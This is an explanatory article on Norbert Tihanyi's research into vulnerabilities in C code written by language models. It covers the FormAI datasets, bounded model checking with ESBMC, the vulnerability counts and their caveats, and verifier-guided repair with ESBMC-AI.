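# Norbert Tihanyi on the safe use of AI coding assistants

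## What Tihanyi advises and how the underlying check works

Coding assistants use large language models to write, complete or edit code on request. Norbert Tihanyi, a security researcher at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Eötvös Loránd University (ELTE) in Budapest, studies how safe that code is. Tihanyi and co-authors had language models write several hundred thousand short programs in C, a language common in embedded and security-critical systems. They then searched the programs for faults with a tool that uses mathematical proof.

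The advice they drew from this is strict about production software and fairly relaxed about everything else. Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024), in *How secure is AI-generated Code*, grant that language models can be useful for simple tasks and scripting. Putting the output directly into production software "without oversight from experienced software engineers is irresponsible and should be avoided". They also see "severe risks" in using such code without some additional framework for validation and vulnerability analysis. Their conclusion is milder in tone: production use "requires detailed risk assessment", and relying on the models there without expert oversight is "inadvisable". (An earlier draft, from when the study covered eight models instead of nine, had "meticulous" in place of "detailed".)

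They do not ask for a formal proof of every program. Such a demand would be hard to reconcile with their description of formal verification as the most rigorous way to check software, but also slow and dependent on specialist knowledge. They do not require a particular tool or say how much oversight is enough, so a team that reviews its code by hand and runs a conventional scanner over it could reasonably claim to comply. The one practice the advice rules out is shipping generated code that nobody competent has examined.

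The group's first paper did not contain this rule. In *The FormAI Dataset*, Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2023) concluded that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo "notoriously introduces vulnerabilities when generating C code", and recommended their collection of programs for testing fault detectors and training models. They had studied only one model, which is weak support for a rule about all of them. The second study, published in *Empirical Software Engineering* in 2025, covered nine models, and every one produced faulty programs at least half the time. Its conclusion kept the word "notoriously" and added a judgement that these rates are "unacceptable" for any model, along with the instruction about production.

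Tihanyi's known position on coding assistants comes from the papers, not from interviews. *A New Era in Software Security* (Tihanyi, Charalambous and colleagues, 2025), the slides for a talk in Ottawa, deals with repairing faulty code and offers no advice to people who use assistants.

### Tihanyi's background

Tihanyi came to the subject from cryptography. A conference biography, MSR 2026's *Norbert Tihanyi*, lists more than 15 years of experience, as a cryptanalyst and cybersecurity engineer for the Hungarian NSA and NATO and as a senior manager at Ernst & Young. An older biography, HITB's *Dr. Norbert Tihanyi*, lists over seven years with the Hungarian NSA. Tihanyi earned a doctorate at ELTE in 2019 and worked at xen1thLabs in Abu Dhabi from 2020 to 2023, eventually heading the hardware and cryptography laboratory. ELTE's staff page, *Norbert Tihanyi, PhD*, lists them as an assistant professor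 working on computational number theory, cryptography and the security of language models.

The group has also worked on ESBMC, the open-source model checker behind all its results. The bibliography *Norbert Tihanyi* includes papers on versions 7.4 and 7.7 as entries in a software verification competition. Lucas Cordeiro of the University of Manchester, a co-author on the studies of generated code, has worked on ESBMC for much longer. So the people grading the models know the tool unusually well and have some interest in its looking good. Outsiders can check their results because the tool and the generated programs are public.

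### How bounded model checking works

Ordinary testing runs a program on a selection of inputs and compares the results with what the tester expected. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check whether a program can violate a stated property. The property is usually much narrower than "this program does its job". Typical properties are that the program never reads past the end of an array, follows a pointer that leads nowhere, or computes a number too large for the variable meant to hold it.

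Bounded model checking is a form of formal verification that searches every execution up to a fixed number of steps for a violation. ESBMC builds a control-flow graph from the source code, which maps the blocks of instructions and the possible jumps between them. It rewrites the code so that each variable is assigned a value only once, which lets ESBMC treat each assignment as an equation. The result is a state transition system, where a state is the current position in the code and the value of every variable, and a transition is a permitted move from one state to the next.

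ESBMC then builds one long logical formula, which appears in both FormAI papers and in the Ottawa slides. Written out for a bound of k steps, it is:

BMC(k) = I(s₁) ∧ [T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ)] ∧ [¬φ(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ)]

The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". The formula has three parts:

- I(s₁) requires that the first state be one in which the program can really start.
- The chain of T terms requires that each state follow from the one before it by the program's own rules. Together with the first part, this describes a genuine execution.
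- φ(s) stands for "state s satisfies the property". The last bracket therefore requires that at least one state along the way break it.

ESBMC passes the formula to a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. If such values exist, the program being checked can violate the property, and the values give a counterexample, a concrete sequence of program states that ends in a violation. If none exist, no execution violates the property within k steps.

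An example program in the slides by Tihanyi and colleagues sets x to 77, y to x·x·x, and z to y·y, all as ordinary C integers. In the start state, the program is at its first line. The transitions then set x to 77 and y to 456,533. The square of 456,533 is about 208 billion, but an ordinary integer can hold at most about 2.1 billion, so the property that the result fits is violated. The formula is therefore satisfiable, and ESBMC reports an arithmetic overflow on multiplication at line 4.

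With fixed numbers, a careful tester would have found the same fault. The method is worth the effort when values come from outside the program. The solver then treats an input as an unknown and searches for any value that leads to a violation, so nobody has to guess a dangerous value.

The main weakness is the bound, because a clean result for k steps does not rule out a fault at step k+1. In the 2023 study, Tihanyi and colleagues had ESBMC follow each loop only once, so it missed faults that first appeared on the second pass and could report the program as clean. In the second study, they had the tool raise the bound step by step until it found a violation, covered every way the program could end, or used up 500 seconds. They put programs that ran out of time in a separate "unknown" category.

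In 2023 Tihanyi and his co-authors wrote that a failed verification made them "100% certain" of a fault. The later paper mostly refers to minimising false alarms, which is safer wording because a counterexample is reliable only if the C code has been translated correctly into logic. While running ESBMC on the first dataset, the group found seven bugs in the tool, since fixed by its developers, some of which produced invalid formulas for the solver.

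A clean result needs equal care, because ESBMC checks only for the kinds of fault it can model. It generally cannot detect SQL injection, in which an attacker smuggles database commands into an input field, because nobody has a workable general model of how a database will interpret a piece of text. It also generally misses design flaws and code that does the wrong thing. For example, the slides include a generated C function named MD5, after a well-known algorithm for computing digital fingerprints of data. The function does not implement MD5, but the fault ESBMC reported was an arithmetic overflow in one of the function's multiplications. Fixing the overflow would make the function pass that check, but it still would not compute an MD5 fingerprint, and only someone who knows what MD5 is would notice. This is probably the best reason to ask for experienced engineers as well as a validation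 tool.

The FormAI studies count a program as "vulnerable" if ESBMC found at least one violation in it, whether or not an attacker could exploit that violation. Some of these violations are security holes in the everyday sense, and others are crashes or wrong answers that an unusual input could trigger.

### The program that adds two numbers

Tihanyi and colleagues think the problem is serious even for easy tasks. To show why, they asked GPT-4 for a C program that reads two numbers from the user and adds them. GPT-3.5-turbo had written much the same program for the 2023 paper. The program reads each number with `scanf`, C's standard input function, computes `sum = num1 + num2`, and prints the result. Most programmers would approve it at a glance, and it is correct for most inputs.

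An ordinary C integer usually occupies 32 bits, one of which in effect records the sign, so the largest value it can hold is 2³¹ − 1, or 2147483647. In binary, this is a zero followed by 31 ones. Adding 1 gives a one followed by 31 zeros, which represents −2147483648 in the usual encoding of negative numbers. A user who enters 2147483647 and 1 can therefore get −2147483648 instead of 2147483648. The C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined, so a compiler may also do something else. This is a nuisance in a toy calculator, but in a program that adds two lengths to decide how much memory to reserve, the same mistake can leave a block far too small for the data that follows, which attackers can exploit and actively look for.

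ESBMC finds the overflow without the user choosing test values. The two inputs have about 18 quintillion possible combinations, and the solver has to find only one that makes the formula true. In the 2023 example, ESBMC's report shows the line containing the addition and gives the violated property as `!overflow("+", num1, num2)`, which means that the sum should not overflow. The verdict below it is "VERIFICATION FAILED".

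For the GPT-4 version, ESBMC reported three violations: this overflow in the addition and a buffer overflow for each of the two calls to `scanf`. The overflow in the addition is clearly real. The other two are harder to accept as described, because a buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. `scanf` can do that when it reads text of unlimited length into a fixed space, but here it reads an ordinary integer and writes a single integer into a space made for one, however many digits the user types. A number too large for the variable is still a problem, because the C standard does not define what happens then, but it is not a buffer overflow. The example still supports the paper's point about the addition, but it also gives a reason to look closely at `scanf` reports elsewhere in the paper's data.

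### Asking the model for secure code

Telling GPT-4 to be careful removed none of the three reported violations. When the request included the sentence "Be careful and avoid security vulnerabilities," GPT-4 added a check that made the program print an error message and stop if `scanf` failed to read an integer. GPT-3.5-turbo had reacted to a similar request in the same way. This sensible check rejects input such as "hello" but accepts 2147483647, which is a valid integer.

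Tihanyi and colleagues then asked specifically for a program that avoids integer overflow, and they report that the problem persisted. This claim is doubtful, because the GPT-4 code reproduced in the paper includes a check for overflow. If the first number is positive, the code tests whether `number2 > INT_MAX - number1`, where `INT_MAX` is the largest value an integer can hold. If the first number is negative, it makes the corresponding test against the smallest value. If either test detects overflow, the program prints an error and stops.

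This is the standard correct test. With 2147483647 and 1, `INT_MAX - number1` is zero and the second number is greater than zero, so the guard triggers. Neither subtraction can overflow, and if the first number is zero there is nothing to guard against. The test prevents the overflow only if it runs before the addition. If it runs afterward, the overflow has already happened, and ESBMC would correctly keep reporting the fault. The paper shows the guard without the surrounding program, so readers cannot tell where it was placed, and the example should not count as a demonstrated failure.

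Their claim that requesting a secure version "is not an effective approach" therefore has a narrower basis. The vague instruction did fail, but on one small program. The large datasets add no evidence on this point, because the authors built them with neutral prompts that never mentioned security. They argue instead from how completion tools such as GitHub Copilot and Amazon CodeWhisperer work. These tools suggest code from the surrounding context, so a programmer has little room to give instructions beyond writing comments in the file, and a model that has not learned to write secure code will continue to produce insecure code. This is a fair description of autocomplete, but the argument is much weaker for an assistant that takes written requests. The authors also list as an open question whether better prompting, better training data or fine-tuning is the right path to secure code.

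In their 2023 paper, Tihanyi and colleagues make a stronger version of the argument, that the difficulty lies in finding the fault. GPT-3.5-turbo struggled to work out what was wrong when told only to write secure code, but it could repair errors efficiently once it was given ESBMC's output. The group built its repair system, ESBMC-AI, on this observation. The disputed guard fits this account rather well. GPT-4 missed the overflow when the request was general but produced the right test when the request named the overflow, whatever happened to that test afterwards. A programmer who already knows which fault to name can put it in the prompt, but a general request for security gave these two models very little help with faults that nobody had thought of.

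## How many generated programs were found vulnerable

The advice against shipping unchecked code is based on two large counts of vulnerable programs. In 2023, Tihanyi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo write 112,000 C programs for the FormAI dataset and ran ESBMC on them. For FormAI-v2, first posted in April 2024 and revised that December, they collected 331,000 programs from nine models. The newest of the nine, GPT-4o-mini, came out in July 2024, so the percentages describe C code written by models from 2023 and 2024.

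### How the group produced and checked the programs

If you just ask a model for a C program, it tends to return the same few exercises, such as adding two numbers. To get more variety, the group built each prompt from one of 200 task types and one of 100 styles. The tasks include a QR code reader, a Wi-Fi signal analyser and a program that hides data inside a picture. The styles include "excited", "mathematical" and "thriller". That makes 20,000 combinations, and the 2023 study used each one between five and six times on average.

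The rest of the prompt stayed the same and was neutral on security. Its instructions were to write a program of at least 50 lines that compiles, to be creative, and not to apologise.

Tihanyi's group kept only code that a standard C compiler accepted. More than 90% of the larger models' output compiled, against 55–70% for the smallest models, mostly because the small models did not include standard library files. The comparison therefore slightly favors the small models, since their worst attempts were never checked with ESBMC. For FormAI-v2, the group also removed near-duplicates and programs under 50 lines. The headline percentage covers 310,531 programs.

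Generating the 112,000 programs of the 2023 study took a day and about $200, but checking programs thoroughly could take much longer. With the 2023 limit of 30 seconds per program, checking would take at most 1.2 days on a 32-core machine. In *Do Neutral Prompts Produce Insecure Code?*, the April draft of the second paper, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) put the worst case for FormAI-v2, which had a 500-second limit, at about 46 days on the same machine.

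### The results

In 2023 ESBMC found at least one violation in 57,389 programs. The published figure of 51.24% is a share of all 112,000 programs, but 5,861 of those got no verdict because ESBMC crashed or its own compiler rejected the code. Among the programs it could process, the share was 54.07%.

In FormAI-v2 the share was 62.07%. The authors ranked eight of the nine models:

| Model | Vulnerable | Passed | Timed out | Violations per vulnerable program | Violations per line |
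|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 51.30% | 12.36% | 31.78% | 3.62 | 0.0234 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 52.71% | 15.48% | 29.52% | 4.13 | 0.0260 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.14% | 4.23% | 36.77% | 3.40 | 0.0165 |
| Falcon-180B | 62.07% | 6.48% | 28.67% | 3.38 | 0.0291 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.08% | 8.36% | 25.88% | 3.07 | 0.0254 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 63.91% | 9.49% | 24.13% | 4.70 | 0.0305 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65.07% | 7.29% | 26.09% | 4.42 | 0.0295 |
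| Gemma-7B | 67.01% | 11.62% | 16.30% | 4.20 | 0.0437 |

The ranking leaves out Falcon2-11B, which the authors elsewhere count among the models with the highest failure rates.

Tihanyi and his co-authors decline to name a winner, which seems right. GPT-4o-mini has the fewest violations per line but also the smallest share of programs that passed. Its programs were the longest, averaging about 103 lines, and ESBMC has to search more of a long program before it can declare it clean. A model can also score well by writing code too simple to go wrong, and the researchers ask whether the programs that passed were well written or simply took no user input.

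GPT-4 appears only in the April draft, where ESBMC flagged 519 of the model's 1,000 programs as vulnerable. It flagged 63.47% of all 265,000 programs in that draft, so later changes to the set of models barely affected the overall percentage.

### Why GPT-3.5-turbo's figure rose

The share of GPT-3.5-turbo programs found vulnerable rose from 51.24% in the 2023 study to 65.07% in FormAI-v2, or 13.8 points. Excluding programs that produced errors, the share rose from 54.1% to 66.1%, or 12 points.

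An experiment in the draft helps explain those 12 points. To choose their settings, Tihanyi and colleagues ran ESBMC on the same 1,000 GPT-4 programs in many configurations. When it followed each loop once, as in 2023, it flagged 399 programs with a 10-second limit and 421 with a 100-second limit. The 2023 limit was 30 seconds, which falls between the two. With the final settings, ESBMC flagged 519 programs, so the new settings alone raised the share by between 10 and 12 points.

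With the loop bound fixed at one pass, increasing the time limit from 100 seconds to 1,000 caught only seven more programs. Fixing the bound at two or three passes reduced the number flagged, to 407 and 390 respectively, because more programs ran out of time. Raising the bound gradually, with enough time for the extra passes, increased the number flagged.

If the deeper and longer search affects the results for GPT-3.5-turbo's programs as it did for GPT-4's, it explains most of the rise. Two other changes also tend to raise the figure. The 2023 study counted violations only when ESBMC finished checking a program within the time limit, while FormAI-v2 counts any violation found before time ran out. The group also dropped the short programs, and longer programs have more room for errors. The average GPT-3.5-turbo program in the draft had about 97 lines, compared with 79 in 2023.

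The types of fault also changed. For GPT-3.5-turbo, reports of following a null pointer (an address that points to nothing) rose from 31,829 to 56,690, although there were fewer programs. Reports about `scanf` stayed roughly the same. None of this is evidence that the model had become worse at C.

### What the 62% measures

Of the 310,531 programs in FormAI-v2, 192,757 (62.07%) failed, 25,674 passed, and 92,100 timed out or caused an error. The 62.07% is a minimum for the share ESBMC would flag, because more computing time would probably add some undecided programs to the failed group and could not remove any from it. If every undecided program turned out to be faulty, the share would reach its maximum of 91.7%.

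Of the programs that ESBMC decided, 88.2% failed. This is a poor estimate of the true rate because clean programs are more likely than faulty ones to end up undecided. ESBMC needs to find only one violation to fail a program, but to pass it, ESBMC must cover every way the program could run. It may well never finish checking a sound program with a menu that loops until the user quits.

ESBMC reported 765,366 violations. The paper's average of 3.97 violations per file covers only the vulnerable files. The average over all 310,531 programs is 2.46.

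Treating the figure as a minimum also assumes that each report of a violation is correct. That assumption needs closer checking for the two most common types of fault, which together make up about two-thirds of all violations.

### Null pointers and memory that runs out

The counts for the nine models add up to 289,548 null-pointer violations, or 37.8% of the total. For Gemma-7B the share is 60.5%. Tihanyi and his co-authors attribute this to unsafe examples in the training data and to the difficulty of managing memory by hand, which C requires.

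A less obvious contributor is how ESBMC handles memory requests. A C program usually requests memory at run time by calling `malloc`, which returns the address of the new block, or a null pointer if no memory is available. According to ESBMC's *Usage* page, the tool assumes that any `malloc` call can fail unless the user sets the `--force-malloc-success` option, which the FormAI-v2 command does not include. A program that uses the memory it requests without checking for a null pointer can therefore fail verification, however small the request.

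Strictly speaking, ESBMC's warnings about unchecked `malloc` calls are correct. The C standard allows `malloc` to fail, careful programmers check for this, and small embedded devices do run out of memory. On an ordinary laptop, a request for a few hundred bytes almost never fails, and when it does, the usual result is a crash. The published totals do not separate these cases from worse ones, such as a pointer that an attacker can influence. I would guess that these cases are a large part of the total.

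### The `scanf` label

"Buffer overflow on scanf" accounts for 214,255 violations, or 27.99%, and is among the top three faults for every model. The genuine form of this fault involves text, and SonarSource's commercial code scanner has a rule against it: *"scanf()" and "fscanf()" format strings should specify a field width*.

ESBMC also applies the label to plain integers, as the example with two numbers showed. The authors say this is because `scanf` and related functions do not restrict the size of the input, which is true of text but does not apply to integers. ESBMC's public material contains no better explanation. The checks listed in ESBMC's *Documentation* include array bounds, illegal pointers, integer overflow, division by zero and memory leaks, but there is no entry for `scanf`. The longer list on ESBMC's project page has no entry for it either.

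The label may come from a disputed phrase in the C standard about results that do not fit "in the space provided". In *scanf crashes on very long numbers*, a 2011 Sourceware bug report on a widely used C library, one developer concluded that the standard permitted the crash. Another, Rich Felker, thought the phrase covered only text overflowing its buffer.

The real fault with integers is that an oversized number causes undefined behaviour. Blake (2020) raised this with the same library's developers in *RFC*. SEI CERT's *INT05-C*, a coding rule from Carnegie Mellon University, advises against reading numbers this way and rates the severity as medium. Qt's version of the rule, *CertC INT05*, adds that breaking it seldom creates a security vulnerability but can easily cause data to be lost or misread.

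Removing every `scanf` report, even the genuine ones, would leave 551,111 violations, or 1.77 per program. The number of vulnerable programs would fall by a smaller proportion, because many have other faults. For example, Llama2-13B had only 2,775 `scanf` reports in roughly 8,900 vulnerable programs. Even if all the reports were wrong and each was the only fault in its program, about 35% of the model's programs would still count as vulnerable. This reasoning is not as reassuring for GPT-4o-mini, where `scanf` reports make up 42.6% of the violations. The labels for individual programs are public, so anyone could recount the vulnerable programs without the doubtful `scanf` category.

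### How far the programs resemble real software

Tihanyi and his co-authors did not run ESBMC with the same settings on a comparable set of 300,000 small C programs written by people, so the 62% cannot show that models write worse code than programmers do. They did compare FormAI-v2 with BigVul, a collection of functions from open-source projects, and found that words such as `if`, `return` and `struct` occur about equally often in both. This is a fair check that the generated code looks normal, but it does not measure how often human-written code fails verification.

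BigVul would have been hard to use as the baseline because its functions come without the surrounding code they need to compile. The 62% is also not directly comparable with the 7.02% of functions that count as vulnerable in DiverseVul, another collection of human code. A function counts as vulnerable there if developers later changed it to fix a known vulnerability, while ESBMC would flag an unchecked addition that no developer ever thought worth fixing.

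The tasks are another limitation. The programs average about 84 lines, stand alone, and mostly do things nobody would put into production in that form. The authors reply that developers used models mainly for small programs and snippets, and that ESBMC copes much better with small, independent programs. This was reasonable in 2023, but it leaves out cases where one component of real software relies on checks in another, which can make a snippet safer or more dangerous than it looks alone.

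The odd styles probably matter less. A "thriller" calculator needs the same overflow check as an ordinary one. But telling a model to be creative and to write at least 50 lines may well encourage extra menus and input prompts, each of which could introduce another error. The authors list the effect of tasks and styles as an open question.

The choice of C has a larger effect. Java and Python check array positions while the program runs and manage memory automatically, so the most common faults in FormAI-v2 mostly either cannot occur in those languages or end in an ordinary error message. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how likely a web application written in either language is to be vulnerable.

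### Faults that nobody can exploit, and faults that ESBMC misses

Tihanyi and colleagues acknowledge that ESBMC finds safety problems as well as security ones, and they did not try to attack the programs. They matched the violations to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. In the draft they identified 42 types, six of them on the 2023 list of the 25 most dangerous. The six include the top entry on that list, writing outside the bounds of a block of memory.

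A fault can belong to one of the six dangerous types without being dangerous itself, as the toy calculator's overflow does. The data record each fault's type but not its severity, so the authors' conclusion that all the models "consistently introduce severe vulnerabilities" goes further than their data.

Tihanyi and his co-authors acknowledge that the count leaves out design flaws and other faults that ESBMC cannot detect. A program with a password written into its source code, for example, could pass every check. Most of the other entries on the top-25 list concern web software, including SQL injection and faulty login checks. The co-authors call these irrelevant to their C programs, which is mostly fair, although some of the programs use databases.

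The 62% is too high as a measure of security because it counts harmless faults, but too low because it misses design flaws. Neither study shows which effect is larger.

### The authors' stake in ESBMC

A British research grant for a project called EnnCore supported both the FormAI-v2 study and ESBMC, which Tihanyi and Cordeiro help develop. The study's main funder, the Technology Innovation Institute, employs Tihanyi and makes the Falcon models. The authors declared no relevant competing interests.

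The results show no obvious favouritism. Falcon-180B ranked in the middle, and the authors name Falcon2-11B among the worst. They also explained publicly that they chose ESBMC because it solved the most tasks within a limit of 10 to 30 seconds at a 2023 verification competition. A subtler risk is that people who build a fault-finding tool tend to accept its definition of a fault. This seems to have happened with the `scanf` label, which was counted 214,255 times and which an outsider would probably have questioned first.

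While working on FormAI-v2, the group reported seventeen bugs in ESBMC, and its developers had fixed thirteen of them by the time of the final paper. Some affected the checks for overflow in unsigned numbers, which cannot be negative. Others affected k-induction, which ESBMC uses to extend a result from a limited number of steps to all of them. A bug there could let a faulty program pass. The paper gives no estimate of how many labels the bugs changed.

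A second verifier, run by people who helped develop neither tool, would settle much of this. The obvious candidate is CBMC, another bounded model checker for C, but ESBMC began in 2008 as a modified copy of it, so the two could share old bugs. The FormAI programs exposed bugs in CBMC as well.

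## Pairing a language model with a verifier

After a verifier finds a fault, someone still has to fix it, and the counterexample it produces is hard to read without training in verification. Tihanyi and co-authors propose giving the counterexample to a language model, which then rewrites the code. They first posted the idea in May 2023 and presented the finished paper at AST 2025, a software testing conference in Ottawa. They call the goal "self-healing software" and have built a working version called ESBMC-AI.

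### The repair loop

In the system that Tihanyi and colleagues describe, a repair goes as follows:

1. ESBMC checks the C source code. If it finds no violation, there is nothing to repair.
2. If it finds one, ESBMC-AI puts the source code, the violated property and the counterexample into a prompt.
3. The language model returns a new version of the program.
4. ESBMC checks the new version. A clean result ends the loop.
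5. If a violation remains, the new code and ESBMC's new output go into the next prompt. The loop continues until the code passes or the attempts run out.

People with a background in verification wrote a separate prompt template for each type of fault, because a general request to fix the code from the counterexample made the repairs much less accurate. *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification* (Charalambous, Manino and Cordeiro, 2024) reprints an early template, which includes an instruction to add a null check after every memory request and the statement that "ESBMC is always correct". The statement is false but practical, since a model that disputes the report wastes an attempt. However, it also means the model will "repair" sound code whenever ESBMC raises a false alarm.

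Tihanyi and his co-authors use the overflow program from their slides as an example. In it, y is the cube of 77, or 456,533, and z is the square of y. When they first asked GPT-3.5 whether the code had a problem, it answered that there was none. When they asked specifically about overflow, it gave z as 208,598,234,889 and answered that this number fits in a 32-bit integer. They caught the error about integer size but describe the multiplication as correct. The correct value is 208,422,380,089, and the fact that they missed the model's multiplication error is a fair argument for leaving arithmetic to a solver.

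The prompt included ESBMC's report of the overflow, and the model changed both y and z from `int` to `long long int`, which can hold values up to about nine quintillion. Changing z alone would not have helped, because C multiplies two `int` values as an `int` even when the result goes into a larger variable. ESBMC found no violation in the new version, and the loop ended after one attempt.

### How often the repairs passed

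For the main experiment, Tihanyi and colleagues took 50,000 programs from the FormAI collection and checked them again, with up to 500 seconds for each. ESBMC found violations in 31,801 of them, or 63.6%. The repair rates come from a much smaller sample of 1,337 programs covering eight common types of fault. GPT-4o wrote the repairs, and at least three experts reviewed each one. These are the results after a single attempt, with the percentages worked out from the paper's counts:

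| Fault reported by ESBMC | Programs | Passed after repair | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array index below the lower bound | 182 | 174 | 95.6% |
| Buffer overflow on `scanf` | 175 | 160 | 91.4% |
| Buffer overflow on `fscanf` (reading from a file) | 241 | 220 | 91.3% |
| Division by zero | 133 | 115 | 86.5% |
| Null pointer | 229 | 184 | 80.3% |
| Arithmetic overflow on addition | 73 | 52 | 71.2% |
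| Forgotten memory (never released) | 187 | 91 | 48.7% |
| Array index above the upper bound | 117 | 48 | 41.0% |

Altogether, 1,044 of the 1,337 programs (78%) passed. The paper gives 90.40% for `scanf` and 70.27% for addition, each about a percentage point lower than the rate calculated from its counts.

An array index usually falls below the lower bound because the program did not check whether it had received any input, and one `if` statement fixes that. Upper-bound faults are harder to repair, and the models often just added one to a limit. In one case, ESBMC reported that an index might not stay below 80, and after the repair it reported the same fault for 81. Forgotten memory is also hard to repair, because the chain of errors often runs through library functions whose code is not in the prompt, and fixing one line tends to move the fault to another.

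Some failures need only a second attempt to fix. For example, if a program computes (A + B) × 1000, correctly repairing the addition can expose an overflow in the multiplication. With two attempts, the success rate for addition rose to 88%.

The best evidence for the pairing is that the models fixed about 31–37% of the faults without ESBMC's output, compared with 80–90% when they had the counterexample. The lower range is not broken down by type of fault, and the upper one covers only the easier groups in the table. Even so, the gap is wide enough that the counterexample probably accounted for much of the difference.

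The `scanf` label, which is doubtful in the FormAI counts, is a problem here too. The `scanf` and `fscanf` groups together make up 31% of the sample, and if some of those reports were false alarms, the success rate includes repairs to programs that had nothing wrong with them. Without the two groups, the overall success rate is 72%.

Later accounts have made the result sound larger than it was. *ESBMC*, a history of the tool by Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), reports an 80% success rate for buffer and pointer faults "across a corpus of 50,000 C programs", but the published repair rates cover only 1,337 programs.

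### A harder set of programs

The 2024 follow-up by Charalambous and co-authors, which did not involve Tihanyi, had far less success. The "AI code" in its title means C code that implements neural networks, not code written by a model. The researchers used a mutation tool to turn 505 such programs into 81,129 variants by making small changes, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. They then tried 144 prompts on 100 faulty programs, using GPT-3.5-turbo.

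The best prompt repaired about 18% of the programs in one attempt. Repeated attempts raised this to about 25%, with little gain after the third. Many of the programs were too long for the model's input limit, so the researchers gave the model either a large excerpt or just the faulty line. The single line worked better. When given an excerpt, the model tended to leave out large parts of the code, and only about 1–2% of its patches compiled. Giving the model a role helped somewhat, but the choice of role mattered little. With excerpts, the roles "Dog" and "Automated Code Repair Tool" tied for first.

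Charalambous and colleagues conclude that ESBMC's feedback made the model perform worse. Their data support this conclusion about whether patches compiled, but not about whether they passed verification. With single-line prompts, 5.3% of patches passed verification when the model got no feedback, 7.1% when the feedback came after the code, and 9.6% when it came before.

The drop from 78% to 25% has several possible causes, including an older model, longer programs and code unlike anything in the model's training data. The two studies differed in all of these. I think length contributed most, because a FormAI program of about 80 lines fits whole in a prompt and the longer programs often did not.

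### What a pass guarantees

When ESBMC accepts a repair, the properties it checked hold for every execution within the bound. In the repair experiment, the bound was only one pass through each loop, as in the 2023 study. ESBMC had ten seconds per program so that the system could run inside a code editor.

A pass also doesn't show that the program still does what its programmer wanted. If the model had deleted the line that computes z and the next line, which uses the result, the example program would also have passed. No general method can decide whether two programs behave the same, so the authors used human reviewers. They also measured how many branches each repair added. The average increase ranged from 0.65 for division by zero to 2.26 for null pointers, which is roughly what you would expect from adding a missing check or two.

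The reviewers seem to have been satisfied with every program ESBMC accepted, since the published success rates count all of them. But one of the paper's own examples shows how easily a repair can change a program's behaviour. The original code read a command and removed its last character, while the repaired code removes that character only if it is a line break. The programmer almost certainly intended the repaired behaviour, but a reviewer has to know that intention to tell an improvement like this from damage.

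### Why the authors combine tools

ESBMC-AI can repair only what ESBMC finds. To see how much that leaves out, Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues, including Tihanyi and Cordeiro, compared 13 static analysers (tools that look for faults without running the code), two verifiers and ten language models in *CASTLE* (2025). Security experts wrote 250 C programs averaging 42 lines by hand, ten for each of 25 CWE types. For each type, six programs contain exactly one vulnerability and four contain none.

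A tool earns five points for finding a vulnerability, plus up to five more if the type ranks high on the list of the most dangerous weaknesses. It earns two points for staying silent about a clean program and loses one for each false alarm. A tool that never reports anything therefore scores 200, and the authors put a perfect score at 1,250. A selection of the results:

| Tool | Kind | Vulnerabilities found | False alarms | Score |
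|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Language model | 126 | 73 | 977 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Language model | 148 | 166 | 956 |
| GPT-4o | Language model | 136 | 116 | 954 |
| ESBMC | Verifier | 53 | 32 | 661 |
| CodeQL | Static analyser | 45 | 49 | 634 |
| CBMC | Verifier | 18 | 0 | 536 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Language model | 83 | 337 | 417 |
| CodeThreat | Static analyser | 24 | 1,101 | −692 |

ESBMC did best among the conventional tools but still missed 97 of the 150 vulnerabilities, largely because the set includes hard-coded passwords, SQL injection and other faults that it cannot model. On a similar mix, the repair loop would leave almost two-thirds of the vulnerabilities untouched. ESBMC also raised 32 false alarms, although its method should in theory produce none, and some of these were reported to its developers as bugs.

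The best pair of conventional tools, ESBMC and CodeQL, scored 814 points, 23% more than ESBMC alone, because the two find different flaws. This is probably the group's most practical result for a team that wants to act on Tihanyi's advice.

The language models' lead needs some qualification. Their prompt explained the reward for a correct finding and the penalty for a false alarm, but static analysers cannot take such instructions. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, since o3-mini's hits and misses add up to 162 in a set with 150 vulnerabilities. More importantly, the programs were very small. When Dubniczky and colleagues merged several programs without vulnerabilities into one of more than 400 lines, the models tended to report nonexistent faults. When the researchers then added one real vulnerability, most of the models could not find it reliably. This test was preliminary, and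 the researchers published no figures for it. Verifiers also struggle with larger programs, while ordinary static analysers handle them better but produce large numbers of false alarms.

The group's survey of the field, *Vulnerability Detection* (2025), places hybrid methods alongside formal verification and language models. In a hybrid method, the model proposes a repair and the verifier checks it, because neither can reliably do both. The same division of labour can also help with the bound. To prove a property for any number of loop passes, ESBMC often needs an invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass. A model can suggest candidates, and ESBMC discards those it cannot prove, so a bad suggestion wastes time but does not make the proof wrong. According to Dantas and colleagues, Lemur, a system in which a model proposes such intermediate facts, solved 107 verification tasks where ESBMC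 alone solved 68. On a harder set of 47 tasks, Lemur solved 25 and ESBMC solved 1.

SecureFalcon instead uses the verifier only during training. It is a detector that members of the group trained on ESBMC's labels to predict ESBMC's verdict. This makes sense where ESBMC is too slow, such as while someone is typing. But a prediction comes without a counterexample, so a repair loop has much less information to use, and it doesn't prove that a program is clean. The detector can also learn ESBMC's mistakes. If ESBMC mislabels thousands of harmless `scanf` calls as buffer overflows, a detector that repeats the error will score well on a test that uses the same labels.

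### Livshits's two objections

Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, criticizes both halves of the current approach to securing generated code, starting with the use of one AI system to check or attack what another has written. Livshits argues that the most important vulnerabilities are rare and appear only after a long chain of conditions, such as an unusual error followed by precise timing. A large program has too many possible executions to explore, so a checker with limited resources has to skip most of them. If it finds nothing, the reason is often that it never reached the fault.

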